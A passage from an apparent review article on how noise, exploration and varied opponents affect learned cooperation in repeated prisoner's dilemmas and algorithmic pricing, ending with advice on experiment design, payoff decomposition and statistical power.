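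The result depends on the discount factor, the weight a learner gives to a payoff one round later. It replaces the chance of another round in the earlier threshold for cooperation. With these payoffs the threshold is (6 − 4)/(6 − 1), or 0.4. The table shows the true long-term value of each action after mutual cooperation when the opponent makes no errors, and the strategies the Q-learner adopted.

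| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Learned without errors | Learned with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 15 | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 6.25 | Grim trigger | Always defect |

At 0.2, the learner should defect, yet without errors it adopted grim trigger. It could try defecting after mutual cooperation only once, because the opponent then defected for ever. All estimates started at zero, and each update moved an estimate one fifth of the way towards the new evidence. A single defection, which earned 6 points, therefore raised the estimate for defecting only to about 1.2. The learner updated its estimate for cooperating in every round of mutual cooperation, so that estimate could climb to about 5, and cooperation remained the learner's reply to mutual cooperation.

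Usui and Ueda then gave the grim-trigger player a 1 per cent chance of taking the wrong action, so it sometimes cooperated by accident after it had started defecting. If the learner cooperated in the same round, mutual cooperation resumed, because this version of grim trigger remembers only one round. If the learner cooperates only when exploring, such a recovery happens about once in 20,000 rounds, but over a long training run it gives the learner repeated chances to compare the two actions.

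Noise made the learner's estimates more accurate here, which led the impatient learner to cooperate less. The patient learner had good reason to cooperate and kept cooperating.

### Two learners and too little exploration

Cooperation between two learners can also depend on missing information. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses tabular learners in the simpler game described earlier, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. Even in the single-round game, two Q-learners with optimistic starting estimates can settle into mostly cooperating if their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 29 per cent when b = 2c. The cooperation disappears above this limit, and Geng and colleagues attribute it to insufficient exploration.

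They found that two learners in the repeated version can settle on either of two cooperative strategies, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. Grim trigger becomes unstable if the learners are very patient and seldom explore, but win-stay lose-shift remains stable, and their simulated learners reliably learned it. An exploratory defection affects the partner in the same way as execution noise, so these learners practise recovering from accidental defections throughout training.

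Tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome in either study. Usui and Ueda explain that after a lone defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting forever, so a player facing tit-for-tat does better by always cooperating, which ends the cycle. A patient learner therefore moves from tit-for-tat towards always cooperating.

The success of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoffs. Usui and Ueda show that the discount factor must exceed (T − R)/(R − P), which is 2/3 for their payoffs. For the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1. Discount factors are always below 1, so two learners would not settle on win-stay, lose-shift, however patient they were. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* adds that the strategy is stable only with a small exploration rate, so this kind of cooperation is compatible with only a little practice with accidents.

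Learners that update from small batches of experience have noisier estimates, and Geng and colleagues show that this noise can move them out of mutual defection even when mutual defection is stable. They demonstrated the effect most directly in a one-round stag hunt, a game where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Noise can also move learners from cooperation to defection. When exploration is rare, moves into cooperation are more frequent than moves out of it if R + S is greater than T + P. A one-round prisoner's dilemma never meets this condition, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S.

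The type of noise also matters. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Q-learners whose payoffs fluctuated at random. They cooperated more when the noise included occasional very large jumps (Lévy noise), but not when it followed a bell curve (Gaussian noise).

### Evolution among unpredictable opponents

In an evolving population, the other players can be the source of variation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, simulated 1,024 players on a grid with the standard payoffs. Each strategy was a set of five cooperation probabilities, not a neural network. Every player repeatedly played its eight neighbours. After each round, the simulation replaced some players, chosen at random, with offspring of high scorers. The offspring's probabilities sometimes mutated to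 new random values.

When mutation and replacement were rare, the population evolved to cooperate. Its average strategy cooperated 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 23 per cent of the time after rounds in which only the opponent defected. Above a critical mutation rate, the population switched to mostly defecting. More frequent replacement had the same effect.

Iliopoulos and colleagues explain the switch by how well players can predict one another. Offspring live next to their parents, so neighbours tend to play similar strategies. Mutation makes that similarity less reliable, and replacement shortens the time players spend with the same partner. Players that remembered two rounds instead of one could keep cooperating at higher mutation rates, which fits this explanation. When the researchers abruptly changed the mutation rate during a run, the population moved from defection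 to cooperation and back.

Replacement is weaker evidence for their explanation than mutation, because it also shortens the game. If 1 per cent of players disappear after each round, two neighbours play about 50 rounds together on average. At 30 per cent, they play about two, and cooperation would be hard to sustain even between perfectly predictable players. Mutation doesn't change the length of the game, but it also damages cooperative strategies directly by replacing their probabilities with random ones.

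Evolving among changing neighbours did not make the strategy especially resistant to execution noise. By the Markov-chain calculation used earlier, two copies of the average cooperative strategy would cooperate in about 90 per cent of rounds without noise, but in only about 67 per cent if noise flipped 5 per cent of their actions. Two win-stay, lose-shift players would cooperate in 86.5 per cent of rounds with the same noise. The average combines many different evolved strategies, so these figures are only a rough guide.

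### Sellers with random demand

Economists have studied the same problem with pricing agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two tabular Q-learners choose how much to produce in each period. The price was a demand figure, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the total output. Under competition each seller would produce 100 units, but they would earn the most together by producing 75 each.

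The agents saw only the last price, so they couldn't always tell whether the rival had cheated. If both produced 75 units and demand was weak, the price was 140. If demand was strong but the rival produced 95 units, the price was also 140.

The trained agents responded to low prices by producing more, which started a temporary price war. They did this whether the cause was a rival's extra output or a bad demand shock. Calvano and colleagues argue that the agents have to punish both, because otherwise a seller could disguise cheating as weak demand. Under a grim-trigger rule, the first bad shock would end the collusion for good.

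Ending a price war is difficult for an agent that remembers only one price. If it punished every price below some fixed level, the punishment would keep the price low and the war would never stop. The agents instead learned to increase output sharply after a large fall in price, then reduce the increase as the price recovered, until both were back at their usual output.

Calvano and colleagues tested this response by forcing one agent to overproduce for a single period. A return to the old output after such a test may partly be a mechanical drift back to a resting point, as with the pricing agents in the 2026 audit. The test does show that these learners could restore collusion after a disturbance, at least with their training partners.

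### Comparing collusion with and without shocks

Costs can fluctuate as well as demand. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Ballestero (2022) trained tabular sellers that took turns setting prices. Each price stood for two periods, and the seller with the lower price served the whole market. The unit production cost was either fixed at 0.2 or switched at random between 0 and 0.4. The table compares the profit-based collusion index for sellers that learned with and without these cost shocks.

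| Study | What the sellers learned with | Index without shocks | Index with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Random demand, rival's output visible | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Calvano and colleagues | Random demand, only the price visible | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Calvano and colleagues | Larger demand shocks, only the price visible | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Ballestero | Random costs, rival's price visible | 0.75 | 0.71 |

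Random demand lowered the index by about 4 points when the agents could see each other's output and by 13 when they couldn't. Calvano and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference to not seeing the rival's output. With larger shocks, the same calculation gives about 18 points. That figure is less reliable because the agents in that test could choose from 27 output levels, but the no-shock figures used for comparison came from the first test, where they had 15.

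The loss in Ballestero's market was small, but the sellers' behaviour changed more than their profits did, and the collusion index alone does not show this change. When costs were fixed at 0.2, 30 per cent of the runs ended with a constant price. None did when costs were randomly either 0 or 0.4, even though a price had to hold for only half of the last 1,000 periods to count as constant. Instead, the sellers repeatedly undercut each other in cycles, because a seller with temporarily low costs has more to gain from taking the whole market.

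Sellers handle demand shocks more easily when both can see them. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) let tabular Q-learners observe current demand before choosing a price. Patient agents mostly charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak. Moderately patient agents cut their prices when demand was strong, which reduced the incentive to undercut when it would have been most profitable.

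This second pattern broke down when only one agent could see the demand. The informed agent lowered its price in good times, the other responded as if the informed agent had cheated, and the resulting price wars kept prices low in both good and bad times. Perception noise creates a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma. Ye's result suggests that variation damages cooperation more when the players interpret it differently.

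### Inferring what the other player intended

A learner could also try to work out whether a defection was an accident. In August 2026, Mahadew and Shock described agents that do this with Bayesian inference, not neural networks.

Suppose noise flips a share ε of all actions, and an agent believed before the round that its opponent would choose to cooperate with probability p. If it then sees a defection, the probability that the opponent meant to cooperate is

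εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

At 5 per cent noise, an agent that was 97 per cent confident in its opponent would put the chance of an accident at 63 per cent, while one that was 90 per cent confident would put it at 32 per cent. The two explanations are equally likely at the 95 per cent threshold given earlier.

The agents learn p from the match. In self-play they plan five rounds ahead, and the chance that the opponent stays cooperative for all five is p⁵. The table shows what they had learned after 500 rounds of self-play, and how often both players cooperated over the full 5,000 rounds.

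| Noise | Learned p | Chance of five cooperative rounds, p⁵ | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 26% | 25% |

Mahadew and Shock place the threshold at the noise level where p⁵ falls below one half, between 10 and 15 per cent. The close match between the last two columns supports this account, but as they acknowledge, three points are too few to establish the exact relationship.

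Cooperation failed because an occasional misjudgement set off the cycle of distrust described earlier, and the opponents really did start to defect. The agents were still good at recognising accidents. At all three noise levels, an agent would excuse up to two defections in five rounds, and even at 15 per cent noise, an opponent that always meant to cooperate would exceed that limit less than 3 per cent of the time.

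The threshold also depends on how often the agents update their beliefs. In preliminary self-play runs of 1,000 rounds with 10 per cent noise, both agents cooperated only 17 per cent of the time when they updated their models of each other every five rounds, compared with 74 per cent when they updated every 50 rounds. Agents that update often react to short runs of bad luck, and each then learns from the other's reactions.

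These agents also prefer actions that teach them something about the opponent. Against tit-for-tat at 10 per cent noise, the full model reached about 70 per cent mutual cooperation, but it stayed below 20 per cent without this preference. The agents knew the true noise level, which was a considerable advantage over the simpler agents in the study. An agent that had to estimate both the noise and the opponent's intentions might do worse.

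### When cooperation changes the game

In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on a state that can change from round to round. Geng and colleagues studied a version with two states, one good and one bad. In both, cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by c and gives the other player a benefit, which is b_A in the good state and a smaller b_B in the bad one. The next round takes place in the good state if both players cooperate and in the bad state if either defects. The learners again used tables, and they saw the current state but not each other's past actions.

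Two cooperative rules can be stable. Under the first, both players cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one. A defection then leaves them in the bad state for ever, as with grim trigger, so cooperating is better than defecting if the discount factor is above c/b_A. Under the second rule, both players cooperate in both states. A defector saves c now but spends the next round in the bad state, where it receives b_B instead of b_A. Cooperating is better if the discount factor is above c/(b_A − b_B).

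With c = 1, b_A = 4 and b_B = 2, the threshold is 0.25 for the first rule and 0.5 for the second. The second rule requires more patience because its punishment lasts only one round, but an accidental defection does little harm under it. In Geng and colleagues' simulations that began with defection, the learners consistently arrived at this more robust rule. It can't work if the two states are too similar. Raising b_B to 3.2, for example, would raise its threshold to 1.25, above the maximum possible value of 1.

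A similar condition applies to larger groups that contribute to a shared pot. The chance of moving to the bad state equals the share of players who defect, and the group returns to the good state only if everyone cooperates. If the pot multiplies contributions by r_A in the good state and r_B in the bad one, cooperation in both states is stable for groups smaller than r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), where γ is the discount factor, as long as γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With multipliers of 4 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, groups can have up to five members. In a larger group, a single defector changes the chance of moving to the bad state too little for that risk to deter defection.

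Learners that cooperate in both states have learned to protect the environment rather than to reciprocate. If an experimenter stopped training one of them and moved it to a game that always stayed in the good state, it would cooperate in every round, even with an opponent that always defected. The changing state deters defection during training, but the learned rule would do nothing to deter it in the fixed game.

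Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) note in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that earlier work found environmental feedback could reinforce cooperation. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) finds that it can either help or hinder cooperation, depending on the social dilemmas involved and on who interacts with whom.

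### Neural networks trained with variation

The recurrent networks of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, under both training methods, when they trained against the mixture of learners and random five-number strategies described earlier. When they trained only against another learner, they ended in mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues explain the difference by breaking the training into steps. Networks that face many unfamiliar strategies learn to identify an opponent during the match and adapt to it. But this adaptability lets other networks extort them. A second network trained against such a player learned to push it into cooperating on unfavourable terms. When two extorting networks then played each other, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and over time both cooperated. Without varied opponents, the networks had no reason to learn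 to adapt, so the later steps did not follow.

The variation in this experiment came from the opponents, and the random strategies included many that defected without provocation. The experiment doesn't show that execution noise would help in the same way. Noise made cooperation harder to evolve in Chong and Yao's co-evolving networks. But Harper and colleagues' evolved network scored better in a noisy tournament after training with noise.

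Deep reinforcement learners can also collude in simulated markets. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports prices above the competitive level for networks trained with PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a network instead of a table. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several learning methods across different kinds of market. Tabular Q-learners colluded in every kind, while networks colluded in some and competed in others.

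The networks' behaviour depended partly on how they explored. Methods that learn from the actions of their current strategy, and so keep exploring as they learn, colluded less than tabular learners or methods that reuse older experience. Some of the collusion in simulated markets may therefore have occurred because the agents had tried the alternatives too rarely, as happened when the impatient Q-learner cooperated with grim trigger. Comparing the same networks with and without random demand, as Calvano and colleagues did for tabular learners, would help to separate the effect of a varying market from that of exploration.

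## Designing the comparison and explaining a loss of cooperation

Many of the studies so far leave the cause of a fall in cooperation open because a measurement or a control is missing. Harper and colleagues, for example, did not report how often the network they trained without noise cooperated once noise was added. An experimenter can avoid most of these gaps by planning the test in this order:

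1. State the claim, naming the game, the opponents and the changes it should survive.
2. Freeze the strategy, including any part outside the network that affects its choices.
3. Record both players' chosen and executed actions in every round.
4. Change one variable at a time, over several levels.
5. Run classical strategies through the same matches as controls.
6. Repeat the test with networks from independent training runs.

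### Setting up the test

The claim that a network "is cooperative" names no setting, so no result could refute it. A testable version might be that networks trained in a certain way choose to cooperate in at least 90 per cent of rounds against copies of themselves at 5 per cent noise. Ye and colleagues propose an audit in which researchers start from the claim and decide in advance which changes are relevant to it. If the result depends on a relevant condition, the claim holds only within limits. If the result depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a prompt, it may come from the implementation. The audit can also end in the verdict "inconclusive".

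Parts of a strategy outside the network can matter as much as the network's weights. Glynatsi (2020), in *Understanding responses to environments for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained eight recurrent networks to predict successful sequences of moves. The networks could choose only after seeing an opponent's first move, so Glynatsi set their opening moves by hand. With the same weights, the best network had a median rank of 0.222 when it opened with cooperation and 0.667 when it opened with defection, on a scale from 0 (first place) to 1 (last). With a language model, the experimenter has to hold the model version, the whole prompt and the sampling settings constant.

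A record of chosen actions shows directly which defections were accidents. If only the executed actions survive, the experimenter can check for excess defections with Longterm tit-for-tat's test from *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If the opponent cooperated n times and the network defected in the next round N times, the test statistic at noise level ε is

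(N − εn) / √(ε(1 − ε)n).

With 180 cooperations, 20 defections and 5 per cent noise, the expected number of defections from noise is 9 and the statistic is about 3.8. Noise alone would very rarely produce 20 defections.

Testing several levels shows where a change happens. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their tabular pricing agents with 15, 50, 100 or 200 available prices, and the collusion index was 0.64, 0.33, 0.24 and 0.23 respectively. Testing only 15 and 200 prices would have shown the fall, but not that most of it came with the increase from 15 to 50. Noise levels of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent would be reasonable. Glynatsi describes "fingerprints", which map a strategy's score against a fixed opponent, such as tit-for-tat, across a range of noise levels.

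The classical strategies provide benchmark cooperation rates and a way to check the software. If two tit-for-tat players still cooperate 90 per cent of the time after thousands of rounds at 5 per cent noise, the program is probably not applying the noise correctly.

### Splitting the loss

A hypothetical network earns 3.00 points per round in self-play without noise and 2.40 with 5 per cent noise. The flipped actions themselves account for about 0.05 points of this fall, and the other 0.55 come from how the network and its copy react to them.

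To separate the two reactions, the experimenter replays the match with the same flips in the same rounds, but against a scripted opponent that always chooses to cooperate. The copy always chose to cooperate in the noiseless match, so this replay shows what happens if the copy never reacts to the noise. The experimenter then overrides the network's choices with cooperation and lets the copy react.

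Suppose the invented network always cooperates after a cooperation and cooperates after about 2 per cent of defections. The calculation used earlier for generous tit-for-tat then gives these long-run payoffs per round.

| Who reacts to the flipped actions | Network's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Only the network | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| Only its copy | 2.81 | 3.03 |
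| Both players | 2.40 | 2.40 |

Neither reaction alone causes much of the loss. When only the network reacts, its own payoff rises slightly, because it defects against a player that never retaliates. Most of the loss appears only when each player retaliates against the other's retaliation. Consistent with this, the network chooses to cooperate in 95 per cent of rounds against the script and in 59 per cent against its copy.

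The separate effects therefore don't add up to the total loss. The network's reaction alone changes its payoff by +0.09 and the copy's reaction alone by −0.13, which leaves about 0.50 of the loss unexplained. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same problem in a simulated hospital where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. They changed one action in a failed treatment and calculated how much of the improvement passed through each party's later decisions. The sum of the separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 per cent.

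Their remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could be added. In the invented example, the network's reaction changes its payoff by +0.09 if added first and by −0.41 if the copy is already reacting, averaging −0.16. The copy's reaction changes the network's payoff by −0.13 if added first and by −0.63 if added second, averaging −0.38. The two averages add up to the 0.55 loss, apart from rounding.

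The copy gets the larger share even though both players use the same strategy, because a player loses points when the other defects and often gains points by defecting. The pair's combined payoff is a better measure of who breaks off cooperation, because it would divide the loss equally between two identical players.

### Recovery after a single accident

In a match with regular noise, a second accident often interrupts the recovery from the first. To avoid this, the experimenter can turn noise off, force one defection in, say, round 101, and count the rounds until both players cooperate again. The match should count as recovered only if they then keep cooperating for some minimum period, perhaps ten rounds. By this measure, a win-stay, lose-shift pair recovers after one round of mutual defection, while a tit-for-tat pair never recovers.

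The results should include the share of matches that recovered alongside the typical recovery time. If six pairs out of ten recover after two rounds and four never do, the average among those that recovered is two rounds, which makes the network look far more forgiving than it is. Forcing the accidental defection at different points also helps, because a network that counts defections may treat one in round 5 differently from one in round 101.

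Escaping mutual defection is a different task from recovering after a mistaken defection. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) presents CAPRI, a hand-written strategy that remembers three rounds and has separate rules for the two situations. After defecting by mistake, a CAPRI player accepts the other's punishment and cooperation resumes. Another rule lets two players leave mutual defection once either of them cooperates by mistake. The experimenter can test for this by starting a match in mutual defection and forcing one player to cooperate once.

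In a noisy match, that kind of escape from mutual defection happens only after an error. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) estimates that the waiting time is inversely proportional to the error rate. One of the two players' actions flips about once every 50 rounds at 1 per cent noise and about once every 10 rounds at 5 per cent. More noise can therefore make spells of mutual defection shorter but more frequent.

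A short recovery time has more than one possible explanation. A player that always cooperates recovers immediately, so *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) requires a strategy both to recover quickly and to avoid too much exploitation by defectors. A match against a constant defector tests the second requirement. An untrained network is also a useful control, since even pricing agents with random tables often returned to their earlier prices after a disturbance.

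### How many observations there are

A match of 200 rounds gives one observation of how well a pair cooperates, because the rounds are not independent. If an early accident starts a cycle of retaliation, the later rounds mostly repeat its consequences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the mistake of counting such repeated observations as independent results. Its example comes from computer networking, where a researcher might count a million data packets from one simulation run as a million results, although they all come from one experimental unit.

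Suppose an experimenter plays 30 matches with noise and 30 without, and the cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 between matches. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two conditions is

±1.96 × 0.3 × √(2/30) ≈ ±0.15.

A fall from 80 to 70 per cent would therefore be compatible with both no effect and a fall of 25 points. With cooperation near 50 per cent, wrongly treating all 6,000 rounds in each condition as independent would shrink the interval to about ±2 percentage points.

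*GYROval* (2026) gives the usual formula for how much such counting exaggerates the evidence, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in each unit and ρ is the correlation between them. In this example, the factor is about 72, so the 6,000 rounds carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 70 matches per condition, and ±0.05 would take about 280. Pairing the matches would reduce the number needed. Ye and colleagues used the same random seed in the conditions they compared, which removes some of the chance variation. If the cooperation rates of paired matches had a correlation of 0.5, 30 pairs would give an interval of about ±0.11.

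Two copies of a language model in the same match don't count as two independent observations either. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a model discuss a budget in changing pairs for 30 rounds. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. Counting the eight copies as independent would have overstated the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

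Zheng and colleagues also had some copies write the same amount alone, and this reproduced much of the shift. In a long repeated game, a language model's play could drift partly because its prompt keeps growing, whatever its partner does. Comparing the game with an equally long one against a scripted partner would help check this.

To support a claim about a training method, a study should count each training run as one observation. Glynatsi entered each network in 300 small tournaments, which is plenty to measure that network, but trained only one network for each combination of design and data. A second training run might have given a different ranking.

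Extra matches can't make up for a shortage of training runs. Suppose the true cooperation rates of networks from different runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rate for a single network varies from match to match with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 10 networks playing 30 matches each, the standard error of the average is 6.6 percentage points. With 30 networks playing 10 matches each, also 300 matches in total, it is 4.0 points.

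With very few runs, a significant result may be impossible. Zheng and colleagues point out that six runs can be split evenly between two conditions in only 20 ways, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10. With eight runs, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

An average cooperation rate can also hide important differences between training runs. If half the runs produce networks that always cooperate and half produce networks that never do, the average is 50 per cent, but no network cooperates half the time. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which repeated a simulated internet forum 30 times with different random seeds, treats the variation between runs as worth describing in its own right. A plot of cooperation rates with one point per training run would show this variation.

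### When less cooperation is correct

Whether a network should cooperate depends on what its opponent will do in return. Glynatsi used an evolutionary search to find the 205-move sequences that score highest against known strategies. Against an opponent that ignores earlier moves, the best sequence defects in every round. For example, it earns 3.01 points per round against an opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection, compared with about 1.51 for always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the best sequence cooperates until the last round and then defects.

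Noise can also change the best reply. With the standard payoffs and a long match, always choosing to cooperate is the best reply to tit-for-tat only up to about 22 per cent noise. Above that level, tit-for-tat's response depends too weakly on the player's intended action. The player then earns more by choosing to defect if its last executed action was cooperation and to cooperate if it was defection. A network that became less cooperative at 30 per cent noise might therefore have learned something useful, but the same change at 5 per cent noise would lower its score against tit-for-tat.

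The experimenter can check whether a loss of cooperation is a sensible adaptation by calculating the best reply to each frozen opponent and comparing its payoff with the network's. The loss is sensible, at least in terms of the network's own payoff, if it brings that payoff closer to the best possible one. The comparison is less informative in self-play, because two players that always defect are also playing best replies to each other.

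A player that keeps cooperating may not have noticed a relevant change. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, lowered the chance of further rounds, which should have made cooperation less attractive. It reports that the models' cooperation in repeated games did not respond. A good follow-up test is to undo the change. If cooperation falls when further rounds become less likely and returns when they become more likely again, incentives explain the fall better than a general drift towards defection does.

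### Reading the pattern of results

The table lists five common patterns and a further test for each.

| Reading | Typical results | Test that could change the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | Under noise, cooperation falls only by the direct loss | Play a constant defector. If the network soon defects too, its cooperation is conditional |
| Unforgiving retaliation | Chosen cooperation falls much further against a copy than against a scripted cooperator, and one accident leads to a long feud | Force a cooperation during the feud. If both players then resume cooperating, they can still recover |
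| Partner-specific convention | Without noise, cooperation is high with the training partner and low in the re-pairing test | Play tit-for-tat and other scripted partners. If the network cooperates with them, the new partner may be at fault |
| Sensible adaptation | Cooperation falls when defecting becomes more profitable or future rounds less likely | Multiply all payoffs by ten. If cooperation changes again, the network may be reacting to the numbers themselves |
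| Erratic response | Cooperation changes with wording or units, or rises and falls across noise levels without a clear order | Repeat with more training runs or matches. If the swings disappear, they were probably chance |

One network can fit several rows. For example, it might respond sensibly to a known last round but never resume cooperating after an accidental defection in an earlier round.

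Software can also match a record of play to known strategies. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trained classifiers on simulated noisy matches played by four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) to recognise these strategies in the play of language models. A classifier with only four labels will assign one to any player, even an erratic one. Before accepting the label, the experimenter should check how well that strategy predicts the network's choices in new matches, especially after defections.
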